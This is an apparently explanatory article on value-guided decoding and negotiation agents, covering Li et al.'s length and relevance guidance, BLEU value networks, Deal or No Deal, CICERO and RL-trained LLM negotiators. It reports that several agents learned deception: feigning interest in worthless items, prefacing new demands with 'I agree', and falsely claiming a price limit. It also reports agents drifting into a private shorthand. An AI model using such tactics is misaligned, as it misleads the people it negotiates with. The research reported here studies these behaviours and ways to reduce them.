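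Josifoski and colleagues recommend value-guided beam search where likelihood is a poor guide. It ranks partial texts by a combination of log-probability and predicted outcome, much like the 2017 decoder that Li, Monroe and Jurafsky also tried on translation. To find out how accurate the predictions have to be, Josifoski's team built an artificial value function for translation that computed BLEU against the true reference, then gradually corrupted it by mixing in the score against an unrelated sentence. With the uncorrupted function, the search produced almost perfect translations, and it still beat ordinary beam search when the predictions were quite noisy. When they were pure noise, tuning on a small set of examples reduced their weight until they no longer affected the output. A working translation system has no reference, so its value function has to be trained on past translations and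 their scores.

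## A decoder that predicts future success

Li and colleagues had already built a decoder of this kind in 2017, with value functions for three outcomes: the length of a reply, how closely it fits the line it answers, and the BLEU or ROUGE score of a translation or headline. Their generators were small recurrent networks, the usual design before transformers, trained by maximum likelihood.

### Training the value function

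The decoder ranks candidate tokens by the score from the negotiation example, $S = \log p + \gamma Q$, where $Q$ depends on the input $x$ and on $y_{\le t}$, the output so far including the candidate. In beam search, the first term becomes the log-probability of the whole partial text. The score still uses only the latest value of $Q$, because each new prediction of the final outcome replaces the previous one.

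Li and colleagues train $Q$ on complete outputs, labelling every prefix with the final result. The many replies that begin with "my" have different scores, so minimising the squared error pushes the prediction for "my" towards their average. The outputs can come from the generator or from human writers, and $Q$ predicts how well whichever source is used would finish the text.

Besides the variance of reinforcement learning, the paper gives two reasons for not changing the generator's weights. A generator rewarded only for length may learn to write text of the right length that is irrelevant or ungrammatical. Adding the text's log-probability to the reward can prevent this, but the trainer must then train a new model for every balance between length and log-probability, instead of changing $\gamma$.

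### Length

Beam search is biased towards short replies in conversation. Short replies are much more common than long ones in the training data, so their opening words get higher probabilities, and the openings of longer replies drop out of the beam after a few steps. A programmer can force a long reply by banning the token that ends the text, but the decoder will already have chosen opening words that suit a short one.

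For this use, $Q$ predicts how many tokens remain. Its input is the generator's hidden state $h_t$, the list of numbers in which the network summarises the text so far. To produce a reply of $N$ tokens, the decoder ranks partial replies by

$$\log p(y_{\le t} \mid x) - \gamma\,\big(N - t - Q(h_t)\big)^2$$

Suppose 14 tokens should remain. One partial reply has a log-probability of −3 and a predicted 11 tokens to go, and another has a log-probability of −5 and a predicted 13. With $\gamma = 1$ their scores are −12 and −6, so the decoder ranks the second reply higher, although it is less probable, because its predicted remaining length is closer to 14.

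Li and colleagues trained the system on film subtitles and printed some 20-token replies. When the input line urged someone called Pollyanna to get going, beam search produced "come on let's go let's go" and then repeated "go" until it reached the limit. The guided decoder produced a question about taking the other speaker home, ending with "get me some ice cream". That reply is odd, but it is a whole sentence whose second half continues the first.

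They then made both decoders write exactly as many tokens as the human reply. Guidance raised BLEU from 1.45 to 1.64, and the share of replies that a trained classifier labelled as human from 3.4 to 4.0 per cent. These are small gains from very low scores. In a second experiment, plain beam search got 4.3 per cent on the classifier test, so the baseline varied between experiments by more than guidance improved it.

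### Replies that fit the question

A reply such as "I don't know" is probable after almost any line. To discourage such replies, a decoder can subtract some of the reply's overall probability and maximise $\log p(y \mid x) - \mu \log p(y)$, with $\mu$ between 0 and 1. By Bayes' rule, $\log p(y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x) - \log p(x \mid y)$. Substituting this, dropping the term in $\log p(x)$, which is the same for every reply, and dividing by $1 - \mu$ leaves

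$$\log p(y \mid x) + \gamma \log p(x \mid y), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

The second term measures how well someone could guess the input from the reply. It is low for "I don't know", which could answer thousands of different inputs. This objective is a weighted form of the mutual information between input and reply, a measure of how much each reveals about the other.

Computing $p(x \mid y)$ requires a finished reply, so an earlier method ran beam search first, then reranked the finished candidates with this term included. But as beam search proceeds, candidates that share a few openings fill the beam, and those that survive may differ only in punctuation or word endings. Reranking cannot recover a more specific reply that the search discarded at the third word. The guided decoder applies an estimate of $p(x \mid y)$ at every step, while the specific reply is still in the beam.

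Li and colleagues tried two estimates. The first is a network that, like the length predictor, predicts the final $\log p(x \mid y)$ from the hidden state. The second is a set of models, one for each prefix length, that learn to reconstruct the input from a partial reply. The reconstruction models worked better, but they needed about ten times as much training data and many machines. They don't explicitly forecast the end of the reply, but their output is still a kind of value, because $p(x \mid y_{\le t})$ equals the average of $p(x \mid y)$ over all the ways replies with that opening continue, whatever the input.

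These are some of the printed replies:

| Film line | Beam search | Reranking | Guided, $\gamma = 1$ | Guided, $\gamma = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "it's an 8 symbol address" | "I don't know where it came from" | the same | "I don't know the exact address" | "it's a very old house in Paris" |
| "what is up with those two?" | "I don't know what's going on" | the same, with a mild oath | "why don't you go back and have a look?" | "why don't we go up there now and check?" |
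| "that's hardly a winning attitude" | "that's the way it's always been" | "it's the only way to win the race" | "it's just a game" | "it's just a game of golf. take it easy" |

The example of the house in Paris shows the danger of a large weight. "House" is a good clue that the input mentioned an address, so the reply may score well on the second term, but it makes no sense as an answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger weights make replies more varied but also more likely to be irrelevant.

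In the results below, the first four rows cover the whole test set. The last three use a separate development set, which is divided into short and long replies at 8 tokens.

| | Beam search | Reranking | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.87 |
| Classifier labels reply as human | 4.3% | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| Distinct words, as a share of all words | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Distinct word pairs, as a share of all words | 1.4% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
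| BLEU, short replies | 1.58 | 2.10 | 2.13 |
| BLEU, long replies | 1.58 | 1.34 | 1.52 |
| Classifier labels reply as human, long replies | 2.2% | 2.9% | 4.2% |

The comparison with reranking supports the explanation that reranking comes too late. Guidance beat reranking by only 0.03 BLEU points on short replies, where a beam can cover most of the options, and by 0.18 points on long ones. But plain beam search scored higher than both on long replies. BLEU is a poor test of conversation because a good reply may share no words with the one in the film. On the classifier test, guidance nearly doubled beam search's score for long replies. The clearest gain is in variety, with almost four times as many distinct words on the full test set. However, the objective rewards something close to variety, and nobody asked people which replies they preferred.

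### Predicting a translation's score

For translation and headline writing, $Q$ predicts the BLEU or ROUGE score of the finished text. To make a training example, the program samples one token from the generator's probabilities, completes the sentence with beam search, and scores the result against the human reference. $Q$ learns to predict that score from the source and the prefix ending in the sampled token. It therefore estimates how well ordinary beam search would do after one unusual word, but the guided decoder goes on to make more unusual choices. Later researchers criticised this as a single step of improvement.

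On German–English subtitles of talks, guidance raised BLEU from 18.9 to 19.7 for a simple model, and from 27.9 to 28.3 for a model with attention, a mechanism that lets the network use every source word as it generates the output. For headlines, where the model had attention and two million training examples, ROUGE-2 rose from 12.2 to 13.2. The translation gains are much smaller than the 9 points that attention added. A minor change to the attention mechanism, which the paper mentions in passing, added more than one point.

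The evidence doesn't establish that guidance is more effective than reinforcement learning, although the paper presents it that way. Li and colleagues copied the scores of the rival methods from other papers: 20.7 for REINFORCE, 22.4 for an actor-critic method, and 26.3 for a method that trains the generator through beam search. Those systems used weaker generators. The model with attention already outscored all three without guidance, at 27.9.

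*An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) also trains a value function, the critic, but uses its predictions to update the generator, the actor. The method's BLEU score of 22.4 was about one point higher than that of likelihood training with the same network. With a stronger network, combining actor-critic and likelihood training raised BLEU from 27.56 to 28.53. This gain is larger than the 0.4 points from guidance, and the final score is slightly higher, although the two systems differ in other ways.

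He, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Decoding with Value Networks for Neural Machine Translation*, proposed much the same decoder for translation. They took the idea from AlphaGo, the Go program that evaluates board positions with a value network, and reported significant improvements on several language pairs. In the reviews that the machine learning conference NIPS (2017) published with the paper, one reviewer called the results "quite significant" but wondered about the training target, because an unmodified BLEU score for a single sentence is zero whenever no four-word phrase matches the reference. Another pointed out that the generators scored about 5 points below the best systems of the time, and read one graph as evidence that translations improved as the predicted score received less weight.

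A larger test at DeepMind also found little benefit from predicting BLEU. *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* (Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues, 2021) added a value function to beam search with transformer models. BLEU fell from 27.75 to 27.17 for English to German and rose from 39.24 to 39.33 for English to French. The guided decoder could run the model 50 times per token, compared with 4 times for plain beam search.

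To find the cause, they trained value networks on different inputs and measured the average error in predicting BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Input to the value network | Partial translation | Finished translation |
|---|---|---|
| Source sentence | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| Human reference | 0.065 | 0.002 |

When the value network was given only the source sentence, its error was almost the same for finished and unfinished translations, so predicting the rest of the translation was not the main obstacle. BLEU measures similarity to one particular human translation, the reference. A network without the reference has to estimate what it probably was, which is the original translation problem again. Bahdanau and colleagues could give their critic the reference because they needed the critic only during training. Leblond and colleagues narrowed the gap by training the value network alongside a second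 pathway that received the reference, and the BLEU results above include this change.

Value functions worked better for a score that compares the translation directly with the source sentence. Guided beam search raised this score from 83.40 to 85.10 for German and from 84.48 to 85.80 for French. But best-of-N, which applied the same score to complete samples, reached 85.11 and 86.12 with the same budget, so predicting from partial sentences had no advantage over scoring complete ones. The score was also a flawed measure of quality. Beam search's German output scored higher than the human translations, which got 81.36, and the score seemed to encourage word-for-word translation.

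All of these outcomes are properties of a single text. Mutual information favours replies that help one guess the question, whether or not they answer it. BLEU and ROUGE favour text that resembles what a person wrote. The value functions don't predict what the other speaker will do next, so a decoder cannot use them to choose replies that make a conversation end well.

### Returning to length

Unlike BLEU, length can be measured without a reference text. A program can count the tokens in any finished text, so every sample from a generator supplies exact training labels. The method also depends on the hidden state containing information about what the generator has yet to write. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* that the hidden states of large language models at the end of the prompt already encode the length of the response and features such as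 the number of reasoning steps.

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, tested this with linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. A probe is too simple to do much computation, so a good prediction means that the information is readily available in the model. When Llama-3.1-8B answered school mathematics problems, always guessing the median gave an average error of 70 tokens in the remaining length. A probe that predicted the total length from the prompt and then counted down had an error of 44, and one that made a new prediction at every token had an error of 37. The hidden states therefore contain information about length that develops as the model writes.

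In another model, Qwen3-4B, the predicted remaining length jumped by 73 tokens on average at the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may simply give that word a large weight. They also changed the length of Llama's answers by adding a scaled copy of the probe's weights to the hidden states at one layer. Their average length ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 normally. The researchers did not measure whether the answers remained correct.

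Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, turned length prediction into a general tool for guided decoding. Their predictor is a separate language model with an extra output that gives a single number. Raw lengths are awkward targets because they range from a few tokens to more than 32,000. The training program instead charges a small cost of $1 - \rho$ for each remaining token, and reduces the cost of each later token by a further factor of $\rho$. For a text of $L$ tokens, the total after $t$ tokens is

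$$G_t = -(1-\rho)\left(1 + \rho + \dots + \rho^{L-t-1}\right) = -\left(1 - \rho^{\,L-t}\right)$$

The target always lies between −1 and 0. With $\rho = 0.997$, the setting for the Qwen2.5 models, it is about −0.03 with 10 tokens to go, −0.26 with 100, and −0.95 with 1,000. The program samples up to 16 responses for each prompt from a collection of about two million coding, mathematics and instruction-following examples, and labels every position in every response. The predictor learns by minimising the squared error, as in 2017. Training on this target gave smaller errors in length than training on the raw number of tokens or its logarithm.

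Converting the prediction back into a number of tokens gives an underestimate when the length is uncertain. If a text is equally likely to have 100 or 1,000 tokens left, the expected number is 550, but the average of the two targets is about −0.605, which corresponds to 309 tokens. The decoder can avoid this problem by comparing values directly.

One of the model's two ways of controlling length is for fixed limits. The decoder takes a set of probable next tokens, usually 15, and uses the predictor to assign a value to the text after each one. For an exact length, it picks the token whose value is closest to the target. For a maximum it picks the one with the highest value, and for a minimum the one with the lowest. On a test that asks for exact numbers of tokens, this method raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 30.9 to 64.8 out of 100 and cut the average deviation from the requested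 length from 71 to 44 per cent. Sampling eight responses and keeping the one closest to the target gave a lower score, 58.1, but a smaller average deviation, 29 per cent. Adding guidance to a method that revises a draft over eight rounds raised the score from 71.3 to 83.6. The test scores only length, so these figures don't measure how much the hard selection rule damages the text.

For gentler control, the decoder multiplies each token's probability by an exponential of its predicted value, with a setting that determines how strongly it favours shorter text. This is the formula for a KL-penalised policy at a single token, with predicted length as the outcome. Zhang and colleagues first compared it with cutting answers off at a fixed length. At about 200 tokens on the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters solved 63 per cent with guidance and 6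 per cent with the cut-off. That comparison is lenient, because an answer that stops halfway almost always fails. A better test is to request a short answer in the prompt and also enforce the limit. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Problems | Limit in the prompt | Length Value Model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500, shorter answers | 39.7% correct at 333 tokens | 47.5% at 317 |
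| MATH500, longer answers | 48.6% at 412 | 50.8% at 397 |
| GSM8K, shorter answers | 81.0% at 198 | 86.3% at 192 |
| GSM8K, longer answers | 86.9% at 211 | 87.9% at 207 |

The advantage is largest where the limit is tight. Zhang and colleagues also compared guidance with changing the model's weights. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, an unmodified 30-billion-parameter model solved 60.0 per cent of the problems with an average of 6,595 tokens. A version trained with reinforcement learning and a length penalty solved 51.3 per cent with 5,599 tokens, and the unmodified model with guidance solved 54.2 per cent with 5,611. The competition has only 30 problems, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that guidance is better in general.

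Unlike guidance, retraining adds no computation per token. With a 1.5-billion-parameter predictor and a 7-billion-parameter generator, scoring the candidates at every step made decoding take 4.55 times as long as normal. Guidance can seldom change the choice when the generator is nearly certain of the next token, so Zhang and colleagues skip those steps. The predictor then runs at 19.5 per cent of steps, and decoding takes 1.90 times as long as normal. If that ratio applies to each token, guidance saves time only when it shortens the answer to less than about 53 per cent of its usual length. In one of the paper's MATH500 tests, strong guidance shortened answers from 637 to 392 tokens, 62 per cent of their original length, while accuracy fell from 55.8 to 50.7 per cent.

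## Negotiation by simulated conversation

The result of a negotiation depends on the other party's replies, so a program that chooses its words for their outcome has to predict those replies. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) did this by simulating the rest of the conversation. They argue that a language model often assigns a higher probability to accepting an offer than to countering it because there are fewer ways to agree than to make another offer.

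### Books, hats and balls

In the task, two players see the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and have to agree on who gets what. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole collection. Some items are worth something to both players, so they cannot both score 10. They chat in free text until one of them declares a deal, and then each separately enters the division. Both score zero if their entries conflict or if they give up, which they can do after ten turns.

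Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 conversations between paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers reached agreement in 80.1 per cent of them and averaged 6.0 points. Each conversation supplied two training examples, one from each player's side. A recurrent network learned by maximum likelihood to predict both speakers' words, given one player's values, so it could later play the other side in a simulation. Another component predicted how the items were divided from the finished conversation.

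The resulting likelihood model wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. It averaged 4.7 points against human partners, who averaged 5.8.

### Practice and look-ahead

One remedy was reinforcement learning. A copy of the likelihood model, A, practised against another copy, B, whose weights stayed fixed. After each conversation, the training program compared A's score $r$ with the running average $\mu$ and gave A's token at position $t$ the weight

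$$\gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r - \mu), \qquad \gamma = 0.95$$

where $T$ is the length of the conversation and $\gamma$ is a discount, unrelated to the guidance weight in earlier formulas. A token 20 places before the end gets about 36 per cent of the weight of the last one. The program used these weights in a REINFORCE update of A. After every four such updates it made one ordinary likelihood update on the human conversations, to keep A's English close to that of people. Training took 4,086 simulated conversations.

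The other remedy, dialogue rollouts, left the weights alone. At each turn the program did the following:

1. It sampled 10 candidate turns from the model.
2. It continued the conversation to the end five times after each candidate, with the model writing both sides.
3. It predicted the division at each ending and counted its own points. It multiplied them by the probability that the model gave to that division, because mismatched entries score nothing.
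4. It averaged the five results for each candidate and sent the candidate with the highest average.

Five simulated endings give only a rough estimate. In the negotiation example from the opening section, if at most two of the five endings succeed, the simulated average for the counter-offer falls below the 4 points for accepting, and the program wrongly accepts. This happens 16 per cent of the time.

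### Higher scores against the simulator, fewer deals with people

Lewis and colleagues tested each version against the likelihood model and against people, most of whom did not seem to realise that their partner was a program. Failed negotiations count as zero in all the scores except those in the last column.

| Version | Score against likelihood model | Agreement | Score against people | People's own score | Agreement | Score against people, agreed deals only |
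|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Rollouts | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

The gains against the likelihood model are large, but that model was also the practice partner in training and the basis of the simulations. The optimised versions tended to rephrase the same demand at every turn, which worked on the likelihood model, but people often chose to get no points rather than give in. The combined system earned 8.0 points per deal with people, so it needed to reach a deal in 59 per cent of conversations to match the likelihood model's average, and it fell just short.

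The paper presents its agents as the first trained end to end by reinforcement learning to outperform their supervised counterparts in negotiations with people. They did so only in completed deals, averaging 6.4 against 6.2. When failed negotiations are counted, as the task's rules require, reinforcement learning lowered the score from 4.7 to 4.3. Averaging over completed deals inflates a stubborn negotiator's score because it leaves out negotiations in which the partner refused to give in.

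Across all conversations with people, only rollouts without reinforcement learning did better than the likelihood model. This is possibly because rollouts choose among ten turns that the likelihood model itself proposed, while reinforcement learning changes the model's weights and can teach it habits that suit the simulated partner.

Facebook, where most of the researchers worked, announced in June 2017 that its best agent had matched human negotiators, getting better deals about as often as worse ones. The combined system outscored its human partners by 4.6 to 4.2. Compared with negotiations between people and the likelihood model, however, the humans' score had fallen much more than the agent's had changed, and the two sides' total had dropped from 10.5 points to 8.8.

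Later tests with people disagree on whether reinforcement learning helps. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017) reports results from 1,415 conversations. A word-by-word likelihood model scored 5.30, reinforcement learning 6.01 and rollouts 6.99. The paper does not specify whether failed deals count as zero, which may affect the ranking. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) found a large loss from reinforcement learning on the same game. The supervised model scored 4.7 with 70 per cent agreement, and the version trained for points scored 2.9 with 33 per cent. The training left out the interleaved likelihood updates, so this was a harsher test of the method than the original.

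He and colleagues trace the low agreement to the simulated partner, a model trained on conversations between people. It often agrees after a few turns of insistence, but real people get annoyed with a partner who never compromises. So a policy trained for points can end up in conversations unlike those its partner was trained on.

### Feigned interest and the "invented language"

The optimised versions also became less like human speakers. Reinforcement learning raised the model's perplexity on human messages from 5.47 to 5.86. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a higher value means the model predicts people's messages less well. Lewis and colleagues also had each version rank 2,083 human messages as possible replies. The average rank of the reply the person had actually written was 522 for the likelihood model, 518 after reinforcement learning, and 844 with rollouts.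 They note that the difference may reflect different choices about what to say rather than worse English.

Some of these choices were misleading. The combined system would open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then propose something else, which frustrated its human partners. In the human data, such openings usually came at the end of a negotiation, and the other side rarely objected afterwards. The simulation therefore predicted that an offer worded this way would succeed.

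Lewis and colleagues also found many cases in which a model first showed interest in a worthless item and later "compromised" by giving it up. In their printed example, only the two hats had any value to the model. It offered its partner the ball in exchange for everything else, including four worthless books. When the partner refused, it asked for only the hats and scored all 10 points. Lewis and colleagues describe this as deception that the model learned without anyone designing it. The example also fits a simpler description, in which the model asked for nearly everything and then conceded what was worth nothing to it. In either case, optimising for points gives the model no reason to avoid misleading messages. People were generally honest in the training data, so a deceptive message has a low likelihood, but a decoder that ranks candidates by expected points can still choose it.

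The best-known side effect was that the agents' messages drifted away from human language when the researchers updated both agents instead of keeping one fixed. WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017) reproduces a sample in which one bot writes "i can i i everything else" and the other replies by repeating "to me" over and over. The agents were rewarded for points, and two agents that change together can score well with messages only they can interpret. Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the paper, said at the time that the researchers had not included a reward for ordinary English.

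That summer, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down after they invented a language, and some implied that the company was afraid of them. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, explains that the researchers actually changed the settings because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and that the research continued. The bots' language did drift, and Facebook's June announcement had already described the agents as developing "their own language for negotiating". It is less clear whether the result was a language. Kahn describes an efficient shorthand and translates one line as a claim to three items, while The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) calls the exchange hardly a language at all.

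### Separating strategy from wording

When the same weights control both what an agent proposes and how it phrases the proposal, training it to score points can damage the phrasing. Yarats and Lewis separated the two by giving each message one of 50 codes. They trained the codes to predict how the conversation would continue, so messages with similar effects shared a code even if their words differed. One part of the network chose a code and another turned it into a sentence, and reinforcement learning changed only the first. Their agent repeated a message in 1 per cent of conversations, compared with 12 per cent for an agent trained in the original way.

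The codes also improved rollouts. Ten sampled turns may be ten wordings of the same offer, in which case simulating them all is of little use. Drawing each candidate from a different code made the program compare different offers, and its score against people rose from 6.99 with the word-by-word model to 7.45.

"Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues" (He et al., 2018) uses categories that a person can read. A set of rules converts each incoming message into a rough label such as propose(price=150). A network called the manager chooses the next label, and the program retrieves a suitable human sentence from its records and inserts the price. The paper tests this method on the items game and on a new collection of 6,682 conversations about goods advertised on Craigslist. In the Craigslist negotiations, word-level reinforcement learning made the agent trained for a good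 price repeat itself, and its three most frequent sentences made up 81.6 per cent of its messages. On a scale from 1 to 5 for human-likeness, people rated that agent 1.7 and an agent that learned only to choose labels 2.8.

Better wording did not lead to more deals. On the items game, the label-based agent trained for points reached agreement in only 38 per cent of conversations and scored 3.3, while the same design with supervised training alone scored 5.2. Like the word-level agent, it had learned to insist on its offer because it had practised against the same kind of partner. Hand-written rules for making concessions worked better. The agent estimated what each item was worth to its partner, then gave up the item with the smallest difference between its own value and the partner's lower value. It scored 5.2 with 72 per cent agreement, and people rated it 4.2, close to the 4.6 they gave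 each other.

### Plans and messages in Diplomacy

CICERO, an agent from Meta, applied the same separation to a much harder game. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and then all move at once. Promises are not binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) notes that self-play alone can find an unbeatable strategy in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but is not guaranteed to do so where players need to cooperate. An agent may learn conventions that work only with copies of itself.

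CICERO therefore keeps its predictions close to human play. A model trained on human games gives the probability $\tau_i(a)$ that player $i$ will make move $a$, given the board and the conversation. The planner then computes

$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_i(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $Q_i(a)$ is the value of the move to that player, given the current predictions for everyone else. This is the KL-penalised policy from the opening section, with $\lambda$ in the role of $\beta$ and human play as the reference. The planner repeats the calculation for all players and averages the results until the predictions settle. It then chooses CICERO's own move by adding the move's value to a small multiple of its log-probability.

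Conversation affects the plan through $\tau$. In one example, CICERO plays France and offers England a truce. If England accepts, CICERO predicts with 85 per cent probability that England will retreat, and pulls back its own fleet. If England replies with hostility, CICERO predicts an attack with about 90 per cent probability and keeps its defences. A promise raises the predicted probability of the promised move, but the value term lowers it if the player would benefit from breaking the promise. The planner does not otherwise try to detect lies.

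The wording comes from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained by likelihood on human games. During training, each message came with an "intent", the moves that its sender and recipient seemed likely to make. In play, the planner supplies the intent. It consists of CICERO's own planned move and the recipient's move that would help CICERO most, among those that the recipient might plausibly make. Several filters then check each message:

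- Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense. In a small test they caught 83 per cent of it.
- Another filter rejects messages that make the intended moves less likely. It removed 24 per cent of messages in a test.
- A value filter recalculates everyone's predicted moves as if CICERO had sent the message and rejects it if CICERO's expected result gets worse. This can stop CICERO from revealing an attack to its victim.

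CICERO's value filter is its closest counterpart to dialogue rollouts, since it scores a message by the listener's predicted response. But the score covers only moves in the current turn, and CICERO does not predict how a message will affect a relationship later in the game.

CICERO played 40 games of Diplomacy in an online league without the other players knowing it was a program. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game. Players often lie in Diplomacy, but CICERO was largely honest because its messages described moves it intended to make.

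The scores alone do not show how much the messages helped. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, had copies of CICERO play 180 games against each other, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, and the estimate was compatible with no effect. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. These games cannot measure how messages affect people, but about two dozen games with human players had similar results. CICERO won nearly all of them, mainly through its choice of moves, but people could reliably identify it, and it deceived and persuaded less than they did.

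### Negotiators built on large models

Large language models write far better messages than the networks of 2017, but imitation still does not make them good negotiators. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about the other side's preferences. The agents represented these preferences accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. They made concessions that the other side valued without asking for anything valuable in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreement. Requiring the agents to state a trade before each offer did not make the agreements more efficient.

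Some researchers add a planner and leave the language model unchanged. In *DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a few possible moves, and a small network trained by reinforcement learning picks the one with the highest predicted value. This takes much less computation than simulating whole conversations. With Qwen2.5-14B on the Craigslist task, the network raised the share of successful negotiations from 87.5 to 97.5 per cent, and a measure of the buyer's price advantage from 0.30 to 0.44. The same language model also played the seller and judged the results. The simulated conversations averaged 2.3 turns, compared with 9.2 for the human ones in the Craigslist collection. The two counts may define a turn differently, but the simulated sellers seem to settle much faster than people do.

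*Planning with Diffusion Models for Target-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Du, Peng and Ning, 2025) uses a diffusion model to plan the whole conversation at once. The model can start from a desired ending, such as a sale at $300, and fill in the turns that lead to it. It also writes the user's turns, so conditioning on success can make the simulated user more cooperative than a real one. For negotiation, the method adds a search that branches over possible turns and passes the reward from each ending back to earlier turns.

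Others train the language model itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer, Qwen3-30B, against a fixed copy of the same model acting as the seller. If the buyer's budget is $B$, the seller's cost is $C$ and they agree on a price $P$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

The buyer earns a reward of 1 for paying the seller's cost, and 0 for spending the whole budget or ending without a deal. An offer above the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1. The training program intercepts any offer from the seller below its cost, so the buyer cannot profit from that mistake.

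Early in training, the buyer learned to open with very low offers, and the seller began to walk away. The reward stopped rising until the buyer made more reasonable offers and the rate of agreement recovered. Later its opening offers fell again, but about 90 per cent of negotiations still ended in a deal. This seller refused often enough that stubbornness lowered the buyer's reward, whereas the 2017 agents had practised against a partner that almost always gave in.

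Liu and colleagues tested the buyer on 128 new products, first with the training seller and then with GPT-5.4, which it had not met in training:

| Buyer | Reward, training seller | Deals | Reward, GPT-5.4 seller | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 0.01 | 73.4% | −0.27 | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 0.77 | 92.0% | 0.41 | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 0.40 | 91.8% | 0.18 | 91.4% |

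As in 2017, the trained negotiator completed fewer deals when its partner changed, but this time it still came out ahead with failed negotiations counted as zero. The paper reports 0.408 as both the trained buyer's average reward and its share of the available surplus on completed deals. The figure cannot be correct for both if a quarter of the negotiations failed. If it applies to completed deals, the average reward is about 0.31, still well above GPT-5.4's. Both sellers were language models, so the result does not show how people would respond.

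Two related projects vary the setting. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) compares five leading models in 15,000 negotiations, then trains smaller models with synthetic conversations and with reinforcement learning against a fixed leading model. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trains a seller to negotiate with several buyers. The seller learned to probe for buyers willing to pay more and earned more than leading models, including with buyer styles that were not in its training.

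Misleading tactics have also returned. In one conversation that Liu and colleagues print, the trained buyer has a budget of $56, offers $30 and claims "I can go no higher." The seller accepts. The reward depends on the price and the budget, so the false claim does not lower it.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the listener's beliefs part of the outcome. After each message, a language model estimates what the listener now believes, and the program measures how far those beliefs are from the truth. Across four kinds of dialogue, language models deceived in about 26 per cent of turns even when they were not instructed to. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for false beliefs reduced deception by 77.6 per cent compared with other instruction-tuned models. The listeners in these conversations were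 also language models.

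## Learning from recorded conversations

The negotiation programs of 2017 learned to insist on their demands because the program they practised with usually gave in. Practice with people would have taught them otherwise, but it is slow and expensive, and the 2017 training run took more than 4,000 conversations. It is also risky, because a chatbot that is still learning can pick up abuse from the public and repeat it. As an example, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) cites a chatbot that Microsoft deleted within 24 hours in 2016.

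A text generator can also learn from conversations that have already taken place. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines offline reinforcement learning as training a new policy on a fixed collection of past actions and rewards. The policy doesn't interact with anyone until training is over. For a sales chatbot, the collection could be old chats, each labelled with the final price.

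The simplest way to learn from recorded conversations is filtered fine-tuning, which applies maximum-likelihood training only to conversations that ended well. The model learns to imitate lucky conversations along with skilful ones, and learns nothing from good replies in conversations that failed. Offline reinforcement learning tries to identify which replies led to good results, so that the model can combine them into better conversations than those recorded.

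### Replies missing from the logs

Q-learning, a standard way to learn values from past data, trains the prediction $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the state of the conversation after action $a$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The target is calculated as if the policy will take its best available action next.

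The maximum covers every possible next move, including moves that nobody made in the logs. The network can only estimate the values of those moves, and taking the maximum tends to select estimates that are too high. Suppose the possible moves are the 20,000 tokens in a vocabulary, all really worth 0 points, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest estimate will be about 4 points on average.

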